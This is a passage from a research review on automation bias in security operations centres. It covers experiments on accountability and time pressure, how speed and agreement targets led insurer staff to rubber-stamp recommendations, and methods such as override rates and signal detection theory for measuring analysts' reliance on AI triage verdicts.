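Kupfer and colleagues tested accountability in hiring. They asked 93 people, 90% of them full-time students, to use an automated rating to help pick the five best of ten applicants for each of two jobs in turn. For each job, the tool overrated two applicants and underrated one. Participants could find the errors by opening pages with more detail about each applicant.

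One group received only basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that checking was essential. A third group read that data-protection law made them responsible for the decision, and that they had to check the rating and explain their choices afterwards.

| Average per person | Basic instructions | Warned of errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
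| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detail pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Seconds spent on interview transcripts, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The group warned of errors checked significantly more than the basic group on some measures, including the detail pages for the first job and the transcripts for the second. The group told they were responsible did not check significantly more, although they reported feeling more responsible. Both groups had read that they must check, so that instruction cannot explain the difference. The warning also gave people a reason to expect to find errors. In Skitka's earlier experiment, too, merely telling students to verify made no difference.

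Responsibility may still have an effect. Each group had only about 30 people, and the 95% confidence interval for responsibility's effect on the number of detail pages opened for the first job runs from about 4 fewer to 8 more. That range includes the warning's effect of about 7 more pages. Kupfer and colleagues also suggest that everyone in an experiment expects the researchers to judge them, in which case the basic group may have felt accountable too.

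Neither instruction improved the choices. The task was easy, and every group picked more than four of the five suitable applicants on average, so extra checking could not have helped much. The warned group still rated their own decisions higher than the basic group rated theirs, at 4.3 out of 5 compared with 3.7. If a SOC warns its analysts about a tool's errors, their own reports of whether they are catching more could therefore be misleading.

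The results may conflict because accountability works best when it covers how people reach a decision. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier research in which performance improved when people had to answer for their process, but not when they had to answer only for the outcome. In a SOC, that would mean asking analysts which logs they opened before closing an alert, as well as whether the alert turned out to be an attack. The evidence is too thin to settle the matter, and Wilkins, in an Arizona State University thesis, notes that little research exists on accountability when people work with automation.

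### What applies to salaried experts?

The effect of time pressure is the most likely to carry over to SOCs, because it appeared among experienced pathologists as well as online workers. Its size may differ, because the experiments timed each item separately, while a SOC usually sets a target for a shift or an average. An analyst with an average to meet can close easy tickets quickly and save the time for a difficult one, which a ten-second countdown does not allow. The effect could also be larger in a SOC, because the experiments were short and an analyst works under the same target every day. Snyder and colleagues' participants accepted more advice by default as their session went on.

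The results on pay are harder to apply to a SOC. Marcoccia and colleagues knew the right answer to every question, so they could pay for accuracy on all of them. An analyst's salary doesn't change with each verdict, and a SOC could reward accuracy only on alerts for which it later established the correct verdict. Analysts would also have to believe that any alert might be checked this way.

Professionals may also respond less than students to a reminder that they are responsible, because they already know it. The pilots in Mosier and colleagues' study were responsible for real aircraft long before researchers held them accountable in a simulator, and a SOC analyst who signs every report is in a similar position. Regular review of individual decisions might have more effect than a reminder, but none of these studies tested that on professionals.

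The child-welfare study shows that experienced staff also differ from experimental participants in having information about their organisation that the model lacks. Staff there could reject a high-scoring report because investigators were overloaded. Similarly, an analyst might close a borderline "malicious" alert because tier 2 has a backlog. An analyst who overrides the tool for this reason is not deferring to it, but may not have checked the evidence either.

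Throughput metrics could also do more harm than the time limit in Haduong and Smith's experiment. Their participants earned the bonus only if their answer was fast and correct, so they risked losing it by being careless. Analysts measured only by how many tickets they close don't face that risk, but none of these studies tested a reward for speed alone.

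## What happens in workplaces that measure staff on speed and volume?

Former reviewers at a large US health insurer say that pressure to work fast led doctors there to approve recommendations without checking them. No known study links a SOC's metrics to how often its analysts accept wrong verdicts. The closest research compares student analysts' speed with their manager's opinion of them, and experts' warnings about ticket counts are based on experience.

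### Eleven student analysts, ranked twice

Gwavava and Morin (2025), in *Mismatched SOCs*, studied a university SOC where eleven part-time students did the first-line triage. They ranked the students on four indicators: average time to close a ticket, tickets closed, severe tickets handled and average time spent on false positives. They added each student's four ranks to get an overall ranking.

They also interviewed the SOC manager and the university's head of information security about what they wanted from analysts. They used the answers to draw up nine expectations, including work ethic, curiosity, teamwork and clear communication. The manager scored every student from −2 to 2 on each expectation.

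| Analyst | Rank for speed of closing | Rank for tickets closed | Overall rank on indicators | Manager's rank | Manager's score for technical proficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 11 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 11 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| J | 10 | 9 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| A | 4 | 5 | 2 (tied) | 5 | 1 |
| D | 8 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| I | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| K | 1 | 8 | 5 | 8 | −1 |
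| F | 3 | 4 | 2 (tied) | 9 | −1 |
| E | 6 | 7 | 7 | 10 | −2 |
| G | 2 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 1 |

Analyst H came first in both the indicator ranking and the manager's ranking, but the two rankings otherwise have little in common. Analyst B was 10th on the indicators and 2nd with the manager, while analyst F was 2nd on the indicators and 9th with the manager. The paper gives no correlation, but its published ranks imply one of about −0.12, where 1 would mean identical rankings and −1 opposite ones. With only eleven people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5, so the indicators could be moderately good or very bad at identifying the analysts this manager valued.

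The overall ranking also counts speed twice, because every student has the same rank for time to close as for time spent on false positives. The speed ranking alone has a correlation of about −0.5 with the manager's ranking. The manager ranked the two fastest students, K and G, 8th and last, and the two slowest, C and J, 3rd and 4th. With so few students, even a correlation of that size could be due to chance.

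Slow analysts may have had harder tickets. Analysts C and D handled the most severe alerts, which often need a longer investigation, and Gwavava and Morin suggest that K may have picked easy ones. If so, average closing time partly measures which tickets an analyst chooses, and anyone judged on it has a reason to leave difficult alerts to someone else.

The paper concludes that the indicators capture technical skill but miss qualities such as eagerness to learn. Its figures contradict the claim about technical skill. The four students ranked lowest by the indicators all received a 1 for technical proficiency, the highest score the manager gave anyone, while F, ranked near the top, received −1.

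All the ratings came from one manager, who gave K and F identical scores on all nine expectations. None of the nine directly measures whether an analyst's decisions on alerts were right, so K's quick closures may all have been correct. Gwavava and Morin argue that analysts who know their indicators matter will neglect the SOC's wider goals, but they did not test whether these students had done so. They leave the question of how analysts see the indicators to future research.

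### Closing tickets or catching attacks

Security companies have published accounts of bad metrics for years. Expel's *Mistakes to avoid when measuring SOC performance* describes staff who added "Device still not connected" to tickets and moved on because their employer counted the tickets they worked. Palo Alto Networks' *Do Your SOC Metrics Incentivize Bad Behavior?* (2020) argues that mean time to resolution suits a network operations centre, whose job is to keep systems running, but can do harm in a SOC.

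In 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre took a similar position in *Could your choice of metrics be harming your SOC?*, a post by Dave Chismon cited in Steelwise's *The only SOC metric that matters, according to the NCSC*. Chismon says that measuring ticket counts and closing times rewards analysts for dismissing alerts. He also objects to counting detection rules, because it encourages analysts to write as many as possible, which produces more false positives. He opposes measuring log volume too, because it gives a false sense of coverage and, as Help Net Security reports, may shorten the time a SOC can keep useful logs.

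Some of these measures would be worse in combination. A team judged on both rules written and tickets closed could improve both numbers by writing a bad rule and dismissing all the alerts it set off.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Chismon thinks ticket numbers can help a manager follow the health of a SOC from week to week, but that managers should not report them outside the SOC or, arguably, show them to analysts. Hiding the numbers would only help if they had no consequences, because analysts would probably work out what mattered if the people who closed the most tickets kept getting promoted.

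He favours measuring the time a SOC takes to detect and respond to an attack, counted from when the attack begins rather than when the ticket opens. Suppose an intruder logs in at 9:00, an alert appears at 9:05 and an analyst closes it as a false positive at 9:07. Two minutes is an excellent result if the analyst is measured on ticket speed, but the time to detect keeps increasing until somebody notices the intruder.

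Real attacks seldom get far enough into a network to provide much data, so Chismon wants simulated ones. A "red team" attacks in secret, which is more realistic. A "purple team" works openly with the defenders and can use the time saved by not hiding to try more routes into the network.

Even this measure is easy to misread. Suppose one team detects six of ten simulated attacks in an average of one hour, while a second detects all ten in an average of three hours. If the average includes only detected attacks, the first team looks three times as good even though it missed four. A SOC therefore has to report missed attacks alongside detection times.

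The number of exercises also matters, because a SOC that misses half of all such attacks would still have about a 6% chance of catching four out of four. Exercises on that scale can expose a serious weakness in a team, but they provide almost no information about an individual analyst.

Many SOCs already report something close to Chismon's preferred measure. ITWeb's *Addressing the 57% blind spot* (2026) describes a survey by the security company Kaspersky in which organisations judged their SOCs mainly by mean times to detect and respond, with false positive rates secondary. Kaspersky adds that organisations rarely assess whether they are detecting the right threats. It has an interest in saying so because it sells consulting to SOCs, but its criticism is consistent with Chismon's. Without simulated attacks, a good average may cover only the intrusions that were easiest to find.

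### Why speed still matters

A SOC that took a week to check every alert perfectly would be little use against a fast attacker. In November 2026, Whitehouse (2026), the National Cyber Security Centre's chief technology officer, wrote in *CTO at NCSC Summary* that several groups were using AI agents to break into systems quickly and on a large scale. The weaknesses they found were unsophisticated and well understood, but he warned that organisations without "strong operational discipline" risked being overwhelmed. A week later he reported that the attacks were continuing at high volume and pace.

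Backlogs can also hide threats. In the opinion piece *The security alerts you ignore are the ones that matter*, Boles (2026) warns that ignoring low-level alerts is risky for a SOC. Suppose 200 alerts arrive each day and a careful team can check 160. After 20 working days, 800 alerts are waiting. If the team checks them in order, a new alert about an intruder will wait five working days before anyone looks at it.

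The same team could avoid the backlog by accepting the AI's verdict on the 40 easiest alerts each day. It would let some errors through, but it might catch more attacks in time to stop them. A manager who measured only the accuracy of completed checks would not see this benefit or have any reason to worry about the 800 unopened alerts.

These are good reasons to measure how long alerts wait, but weaker reasons to measure how long each analyst spends on an alert, since an analyst can cut that time without alerts being handled any sooner, for example by leaving hard tickets for colleagues. Measuring waits carries some of the same risk, because a team under pressure to clear its queue may also start skimming.

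### Bulk denials at Cigna

Health insurers also employ people to review recommendations at speed. Many US states require one of an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer refuses to pay for treatment on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on how the insurer Cigna handled these reviews for certain routine tests and procedures.

A program called PXDX checked each claim against a list of the procedures that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Claims that did not match went to a company doctor, who could reject them without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to reject 50. The doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

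Reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 20,000 hours at four minutes each, the time Cigna allotted to a different type of review. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months. At four minutes each, that would be about 8,000 hours of work, while a full-time employee works perhaps 350 hours in two months.

The scorecard cannot be the main reason that doctors skipped the files, because nobody could have read them even with a relaxed target. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims and that manual review would have meant hiring many more doctors. Automation bias is a poor name for this, because the process gave the doctors no real chance to use their own judgement. A SOC could create the same situation by giving one analyst a thousand "benign" verdicts and a button that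 closes them all.

Some denials were wrong. One patient, a physician, appealed for months over a $350 vitamin D test until an outside reviewer found that he had needed it. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. Patients with a good case may appeal more often, but many mistakes would probably never be discovered, and the same is probably true of attacks that analysts close as false positives.

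Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings and that doctors could not reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment. Former employees disputed Cigna's account of the system's purpose.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In their complaint, quoted in Crooks and Liars (2023), they call PXDX an "improper scheme" for automatically denying payments that Cigna owed and allege that it broke a California competition law. A congressional committee and the US Department of Labor also opened inquiries, and the department was still examining such practices in April 2024.

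### Reviewing other people's recommendations against the clock

Another Cigna process resembles alert triage more closely, although nurses, not software, made the recommendations. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the experience of Debby Day, who reviewed cases that nurses had flagged for denial or were unsure about. Unlike the doctors in the bulk system, she had the patient's records and was supposed to read them.

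Cigna sent more than 70 of its doctors a monthly dashboard that allowed them to compare their output. It gave each type of case a "handle time", such as four minutes for a request to approve a treatment in advance. Cigna would not say how it calculated the productivity score on the dashboard, but the reporters found a formula that exactly reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors:

Score = (cases handled × minutes allotted per case) / minutes worked

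The top line is the total for all the types of case a doctor handles. A doctor who spent a 480-minute day on four-minute cases would need to decide 120 of them to score 100%. In 2020 Cigna put Day on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70%, or 84 four-minute cases a day, and told her she could lose her job if she failed.

If it takes 1 minute to accept a nurse's recommendation and 15 to check it against the records, a doctor who makes 84 decisions in 480 minutes can check at most 28 of them, or a third. Like an analyst with too many alerts, the doctor has to accept the rest unchecked or miss the target.

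Day and another former Cigna doctor said that pasting in the nurse's wording for a denial and moving on was common enough to have a name, "click and close". The other doctor said, "Sometimes you just have to accept the nurse", and blamed having too much work, which may be a separate cause from the dashboard. Day said some of her colleagues denied requests quickly to keep pace.

The nurses' recommendations contained errors that a careful reader could find. One nurse recommended refusing a neck ultrasound as unnecessary, when the patient's injury was to the hip. In another case, a nurse had entered the mother's name instead of her newborn's, and Day believed Cigna would have refused payment if she had not corrected it.

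This case is the best match to a SOC among the insurance cases because it combined speed targets, wrong recommendations and evidence the doctors could check. But the account rests on testimony from three former doctors, one of whom had been in a long dispute with the company. Nobody counted how often doctors accepted a wrong recommendation or compared doctors with and without targets.

Cigna described Day as a "disgruntled former employee" and said it did not allow doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation. It said that handle times were averages, that it mainly used the dashboard to plan staffing, and that the reporters' copy of it was inaccurate. It also denied tying doctors' pay to handle times. But in a 2019 email, Day's manager listed transaction volume among the factors that determined raises, bonuses and stock awards.

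The company argued that a doctor in a hurry would approve everything, because denying a request takes longer than approving it. The former doctor who described accepting nurses' recommendations said denying was quicker, because the nurse had already written the denial. If the doctor is right, the speed target favoured whichever decision came with the paperwork finished. In a SOC, an AI tool that drafts a closing report but leaves the analyst to write the escalation would favour closing alerts in the same way.

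Day repeatedly asked how Cigna measured quality. She and others wanted to know how often patients won appeals against doctors' decisions, and she said nobody would tell them. Rucker and Armstrong mention that the pharmacy chain Walgreens dropped speed from its pharmacists' performance reviews in 2022, after some people alleged that it could lead to dangerous mistakes. They do not report whether mistakes became less common.

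### A target for agreeing with the algorithm

The company naviHealth, which the insurance group UnitedHealth bought in 2020, manages care for older patients after they leave hospital. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares each patient with 6 million others in a database to predict how long they will need to stay in a facility such as a nursing home. An investigation by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT, reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, begins with an 85-year-old woman who had broken her shoulder. The algorithm predicted that she could leave after 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th, although she could not dress herself or use a walker without help. A federal judge later ruled that she was owed thousands of dollars.

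Internal documents set naviHealth's staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, according to *Breaking News* (2023), a newsletter that summarises a later article by the same reporters. Former employees said they risked discipline or dismissal if they missed the target. KFF Health News' *Care Denials By UnitedHealth Were Driven By Algorithms, Staff Allege* describes staff having to cut off payments "in lockstep" with the algorithm.

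A one per cent margin on a predicted stay of 16.6 days is about four hours. If the company applied the target to the average across many patients, an employee with 50 patients and 800 predicted days would have eight spare days in total. One patient who recovered slowly and stayed ten extra days would exceed that, and other patients would have to leave early to make up the difference.

The company said it used the tool as a guide to what care a patient might need, and based coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the patient's insurance plan. According to Goldsmith Awards' *Denied by AI*, the STAT series prompted federal regulators to issue new rules.

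### Why the two kinds of target need different remedies

Cigna's dashboard and naviHealth's 1% target would both lead staff to accept wrong recommendations. Measuring speed, as Cigna's dashboard does, discourages staff from checking, though anyone who does find an error can usually correct it with little extra effort. Under an agreement target like naviHealth's, staff can check recommendations but are penalized for rejecting the wrong ones.

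A small calculation shows how strong the second effect can be. Let a right decision be worth 1 more to an employee than a wrong one, and let q be the chance, after checking, that the tool is wrong. Accepting the output is then worth 1 − q. Overriding it is worth q − d, where d is the penalty for disagreeing. The employee overrides only if q − d is greater than 1 − q, which gives:

q > (1 + d)/2

Without a penalty for overriding the tool, the employee overrides it whenever it is more likely wrong than right. With a penalty of 0.6, the employee overrides it only when more than 80% sure that it is wrong. With a penalty of 1 or more, the employee never overrides it, even when certain that it is wrong, and so has no reason to check its verdicts.

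In practice, a much smaller penalty could stop overrides completely, because a manager can see every disagreement on a dashboard but may never learn which decisions were wrong. If managers learn of only one wrong decision in ten, a penalty of 0.1 is enough.

| | Speed target | Agreement target |
|---|---|---|
| What costs the employee | Time spent checking | Disagreeing with the tool |
| Does the employee know the output is wrong? | Usually not, having skipped the check | Possibly |
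| Which outputs does it favour? | Those that are quickest to act on | All of them |
| Would quicker checks help? | Yes | Very little |

An employee who follows a tool despite knowing that it is wrong does not show automation bias, because the employer has overruled their judgement. Training them to be more sceptical would be pointless, and displaying the evidence better would only make the errors more obvious to someone who could not act on them. With a speed target, the SOC can at least make checking faster.

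Agreement targets also spoil the data that could show whether a tool works. If staff end payments on the day the algorithm predicts, patients' stays will match its predictions even when those predictions are poor. The same could happen with triage tools that learn from analysts' past decisions, like the earlier system AACT. If analysts felt obliged to agree with such a tool, it would learn from its own mistakes as though experts had confirmed them.

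The leading measures in Kaspersky's and Crowley's surveys of SOCs are times and counts, not agreement with a tool. But analysts can still face an unwritten agreement target. A manager might treat a high agreement rate as proof that an expensive tool was worth buying, and then question the analysts who lower it. A speed target can also unintentionally reward agreement. If an analyst can accept a verdict with one click but has to write a five-minute explanation for every override, each disagreement leaves less time to close other tickets.

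### Why nobody has measured the effect in a SOC

Researchers can link a SOC's metrics to wrong verdicts only if they know which verdicts were wrong and compare analysts who work under different metrics. No existing study does both. Gwavava and Morin had data on speed but not on whether the students' decisions were right. Bono planted wrong verdicts but paid all of his analysts under the same scheme.

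Waiting for errors to occur naturally would take too long. Suppose analysts accept 46% of wrong "benign" verdicts without a ticket target, as they did in Bono's trial, and 60% with one. Researchers would need about 200 wrong verdicts under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If one "benign" verdict in 330,000 is wrong, as in the earlier illustration, those 400 errors would be spread over 132 million alerts. Even a SOC that received 134,000 alerts a day would take nearly three years to reach that total, and someone would still have to identify the 400 errors.

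## How can an analyst's reliance on automation be measured?

Measuring reliance takes at least two numbers: how often an analyst accepts wrong verdicts and how often the analyst rejects right ones. A SOC can calculate them only if it finds out which verdicts were wrong, including those that nobody questioned. Researchers have not settled on a standard measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found three competing approaches to measuring reliance. In 20 of the experiments, the participants had no relevant expertise.

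### Counting overrides

Three simple measures come from counting overrides:

Override rate = overrides / all verdicts

Override accuracy = right overrides / all overrides

Error-catch rate = wrong verdicts overridden / all wrong verdicts

Suppose a tool labels 1,000 alerts benign, but 30 of them are attacks. Two analysts each review all 1,000 and either accept the verdict or escalate the alert.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
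|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 10 | 50 |
| Right overrides (attacks caught) | 9 | 25 |
| Override rate | 1% | 5% |
| Override accuracy | 90% | 50% |
| Error-catch rate | 30% | 83% |
| Attacks missed | 21 | 5 |
| Harmless alerts escalated | 1 | 25 |
| Total errors | 22 | 30 |
| Cost, if a missed attack counts as ten needless escalations | 211 | 75 |

A has higher override accuracy and makes fewer errors in total, but B catches almost three times as many attacks. If a missed attack is k times as bad as a needless escalation, A's weighted error total is 21k + 1 and B's is 5k + 25, so B does better whenever k is above 1.5.

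In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) simulated triage on a public set of network records and assumed that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, an analyst should escalate any alert with at least a 1 in 11 (about 9%) chance of being an attack. B made 40 more overrides than A, and 16 of them (40%) were right, so the extra escalations were well worth making. An analyst whose overrides are right 90% of the time may therefore be overriding far too seldom.

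The override rate is even less informative on its own, because an analyst who escalated ten alerts at random would have the same rate as A. Researchers often report its opposite, the agreement fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of all decisions that match the system's. Eight of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used it.

A low override rate is easy to misread as extreme over-reliance. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites reports that prison officials in Catalonia disagree with an algorithm's ratings of prisoners only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures don't establish over-reliance, because the 3.2% covers all ratings and the 18% covers only the high ones. If the algorithm gave 4% of prisoners a high rating,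 about 3.3% of all ratings would be mistaken high ones, roughly as many as officials override. The figures also can't show whether officials override the right ratings.

A score that combines responses to right and wrong advice can rise even when people catch no more errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of cases in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The gain came from people accepting more of the right advice. They overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

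### Too few overrides, or the wrong ones?

An analyst can override too few verdicts, too many, or the right number but the wrong ones. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these problems by imagining an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI as often as the real person does, but chooses the best cases for doing so.

A simplified version works for analysts A and B, using the ten-to-one cost. Suppose an ideal analyst could recognise all 30 attacks from the evidence. With only ten overrides, the number A made, that analyst would still miss 20 attacks, at a cost of 200. So 200 of A's 211 comes from overriding too seldom, and 11 from choosing the wrong alerts to override. With B's 50 overrides, the ideal analyst would catch every attack but needlessly escalate 20 alerts, at a cost of 20, so the other 55 of B's 75 comes from choosing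 the wrong alerts. A should escalate more, while B needs help telling attacks from harmless activity.

Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker can use only the available information, so it would also miss attacks that look harmless. The split would then attribute less of the blame to the analyst's choices.

Their method also resolves a contradiction in the research. People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow the AI more. Yet researchers who count errors case by case often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests the opposite. Following the AI more can still be best for people who cannot tell when it is wrong, as with the physicians who would have scored higher by copying GPT-4.

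### What would the analyst have decided alone?

Comparing people's answers before and after they see the AI's advice shows how far it changed their decisions. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, calculate two ratios from these answers:

Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

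Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Each ratio runs from 0 to 1, and a perfect score is 1 on both. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 for AI reliance and 0 for self-reliance, and someone who never changes an answer scores the reverse.

Neither ratio counts cases in which the first answer matches the advice. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, researchers can't infer reliance from those cases, since the person may have ignored the advice or been reassured by it. Excluding them makes sense in a study of influence, but a SOC would also need the error-catch rate, because the ratios leave out every attack that both the analyst and the tool judged benign.

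Schemmer and colleagues tried the ratios on 200 online participants, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was right about half of the reviews. People corrected about 30% of their wrong answers after right advice and kept about 72% of their right answers after wrong advice. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer, people corrected 39% and kept 69%, but only the rise in corrections was statistically significant. Haduong and Smith later used the same ratios to study deadlines and penalties.

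A much larger analysis, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern. It combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where they were right. By this measure, wrongly rejecting the AI's answer was a bigger problem than wrongly deferring to it.

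Bono did not record first answers, but his control group provides a rough substitute. The unaided analysts caught 83% of the malicious emails that carried a wrong "benign" verdict, while the analysts who saw the verdict caught 54%. If the verdict never prompted anyone to catch an email they would otherwise have missed, then about 65% (54/83) of the analysts who would have caught an email alone still caught it after seeing the verdict, compared with 72% and 80% in the other studies. The tasks were very different, but the lower figure may also reflect that Bono's analysts saw the verdict before committing to an answer.

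### Does judging first reduce compliance?

If committing to an answer makes people harder to mislead, measuring their reliance by asking for their own judgement first would also reduce that reliance. Agudo and colleagues tested this in two experiments in which members of the public read witness statements and judged whether defendants were guilty. An invented AI system rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low. Half the participants gave their own judgement and then confirmed or changed the AI's rating. The other half did these steps in the opposite order.

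The first experiment had 150 participants and three cases, and the AI contradicted the witnesses in the last one. The second had 260 participants and nine cases, and the AI's rating was wrong in three of them. The table covers only the cases in which the AI was wrong.

| | Judged first | Saw the AI's rating first |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: right in their own judgement | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| First experiment: right when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |
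| First experiment: accepted the wrong rating | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| Second experiment: accepted at least one of three wrong ratings | 21.1% | 24.2% |
| Second experiment: right in all three cases when confirming or changing the rating | 31.3% | 29.5% |

People who judged before seeing the wrong rating were more accurate at first, but they lost much of that advantage once they saw it. In the first experiment, the share who were right fell from 66.2% to 43.2%, which was not significantly better than the share in the group that saw the rating first. In the second experiment, compliance barely differed between the groups. The published counts are consistent with anything from about 13 percentage points less compliance among those who judged first to 7 points more, so judging first could still have a useful benefit.

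Many people who rejected the wrong rating still didn't give the right answer, because they could choose "medium" instead of "high" or "low". Similarly, a SOC analyst who changes a wrong "benign" verdict to "uncertain" has overridden it but has not identified the attack. A SOC that measures overrides has to decide in advance whether this counts as catching the error.

Other experiments have been more encouraging. In one by Buçinca and colleagues, described by Agudo and colleagues, people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing the AI's wrong suggestion followed it less often and were more accurate, though some participants still followed it. The evidence supports recording a first answer to measure reliance, but it is too mixed to conclude that doing so will prevent overreliance.

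Agudo and colleagues suggest having people judge first and sending disagreements with the AI to a third party. Berger and colleagues calculated how well this would work, using answers that people had given without seeing any advice. If the first person and the AI agreed, their answer stood, and if they disagreed, a second person broke the tie. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, but it was about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The tie-breaker rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, while advised people who had started with the right answer kept it 80% of the time. The overall gain came from accepting more of the AI's right answers, which were far more common than its wrong ones. A SOC that mainly wants to catch wrong "benign" verdicts might therefore do worse with this arrangement,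 and it would need a second analyst for between a fifth and a half of the alerts.

Recording a first answer on every alert would also use up most of the time that a triage tool saves. Hiding the verdict on a random sample of alerts would take less time. At ten minutes each, 20 alerts a week would take an analyst a little over three hours.

### Worse judgement, or a higher threshold?

Analysts who start missing more attacks may have become worse at recognising them, or they may want more evidence before they call anything malicious. Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, can separate these explanations. It describes a person's decisions with two numbers. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the person tells attacks from harmless activity. The criterion, written c, measures how much evidence the person wants before deciding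 that something is an attack. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, propose the standard formulas for scoring people who check AI-written work:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of attacks the person flags, and F is the share of harmless items they flag. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. A positive c means the person is reluctant to call things malicious, and a negative c means they do so readily.

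Among the emails that Microsoft's agent labelled benign, Bono's control group flagged 83% of the malicious ones and 35% of the harmless ones. Those shares convert to z-scores of 0.95 and −0.39. Subtracting the second from the first gives a d′ of 1.34, and halving their sum and changing its sign gives a c of −0.28. The aware group, which saw the verdicts, flagged 54% and 14%, which convert to 0.10 and −1.08 and give a d′ of 1.18 and a c of 0.49.

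| Agent's verdict | Group | Malicious emails flagged | Harmless emails flagged | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Control | 83% | 35% | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| Benign | Aware | 54% | 14% | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Malicious | Control | 82% | 48% | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Malicious | Aware | 88% | 54% | 1.1 | −0.6 |

Bono does not report d′ or c, so these values come from applying the formulas to his published group averages, which is cruder than calculating them for each analyst. The small fall in sensitivity on the "benign" emails could be chance, but the data are also consistent with a real fall of half a point.

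The change in the criterion is much larger. Analysts who saw a "benign" verdict were about as good at telling malicious emails from harmless ones, but they required considerably more evidence before calling one malicious. The verdict is the obvious cause, though the order of the queue may have contributed. A "malicious" verdict moved the criterion slightly in the other direction, but this shift could easily be due to chance.

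A higher threshold isn't necessarily a mistake. If an email already has a "benign" verdict from a good tool, it makes sense to ask for stronger evidence before calling it malicious. Peh and colleagues give the rule for the best threshold, which in a simple form is:

β = (share harmless / share malicious) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed attack)

β is how many times likelier the evidence should be in an attack than in harmless activity before the analyst flags it. In the usual bell-curve model, the best criterion is the natural logarithm of β divided by d′. The aware group knew that about one "benign" verdict in 20 was wrong, so the first fraction is 95/5, or 19. The table uses the group's d′ of 1.18.

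| Cost of a missed attack, in false alarms | β | Best criterion | How the aware group's 0.5 compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the trial's points) | 4.75 | 1.3 | Too suspicious |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.5 | About right |
| 100 | 0.19 | −1.4 | Far too accepting |

The same decisions can therefore count as under-reliance or over-reliance, depending on how much harm a missed email does. A SOC can't judge whether its analysts accept too many verdicts until it has decided roughly how much harm a missed attack does.

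A more controlled experiment also found that AI advice can move the threshold without changing sensitivity. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was present. Their threshold, measured as the criterion, was 0.19 lower than that of people working alone, and 0.34 lower when the AI added an explanation. People who could explore the AI's evidence but received no recommendation kept about the same threshold as those working alone, although they took the longest.

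Participants who knew more about the subject had better sensitivity, but their thresholds were no different. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as open to this bias. That goes beyond their evidence, because the participants were members of the public solving word puzzles. Their result still shows why a SOC shouldn't rely on overall accuracy to tell whether a tool has changed analysts' decisions.

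### Where do the true answers come from?

A SOC could ask a second analyst to recheck closed alerts, but the result depends on which alerts the second analyst sees.

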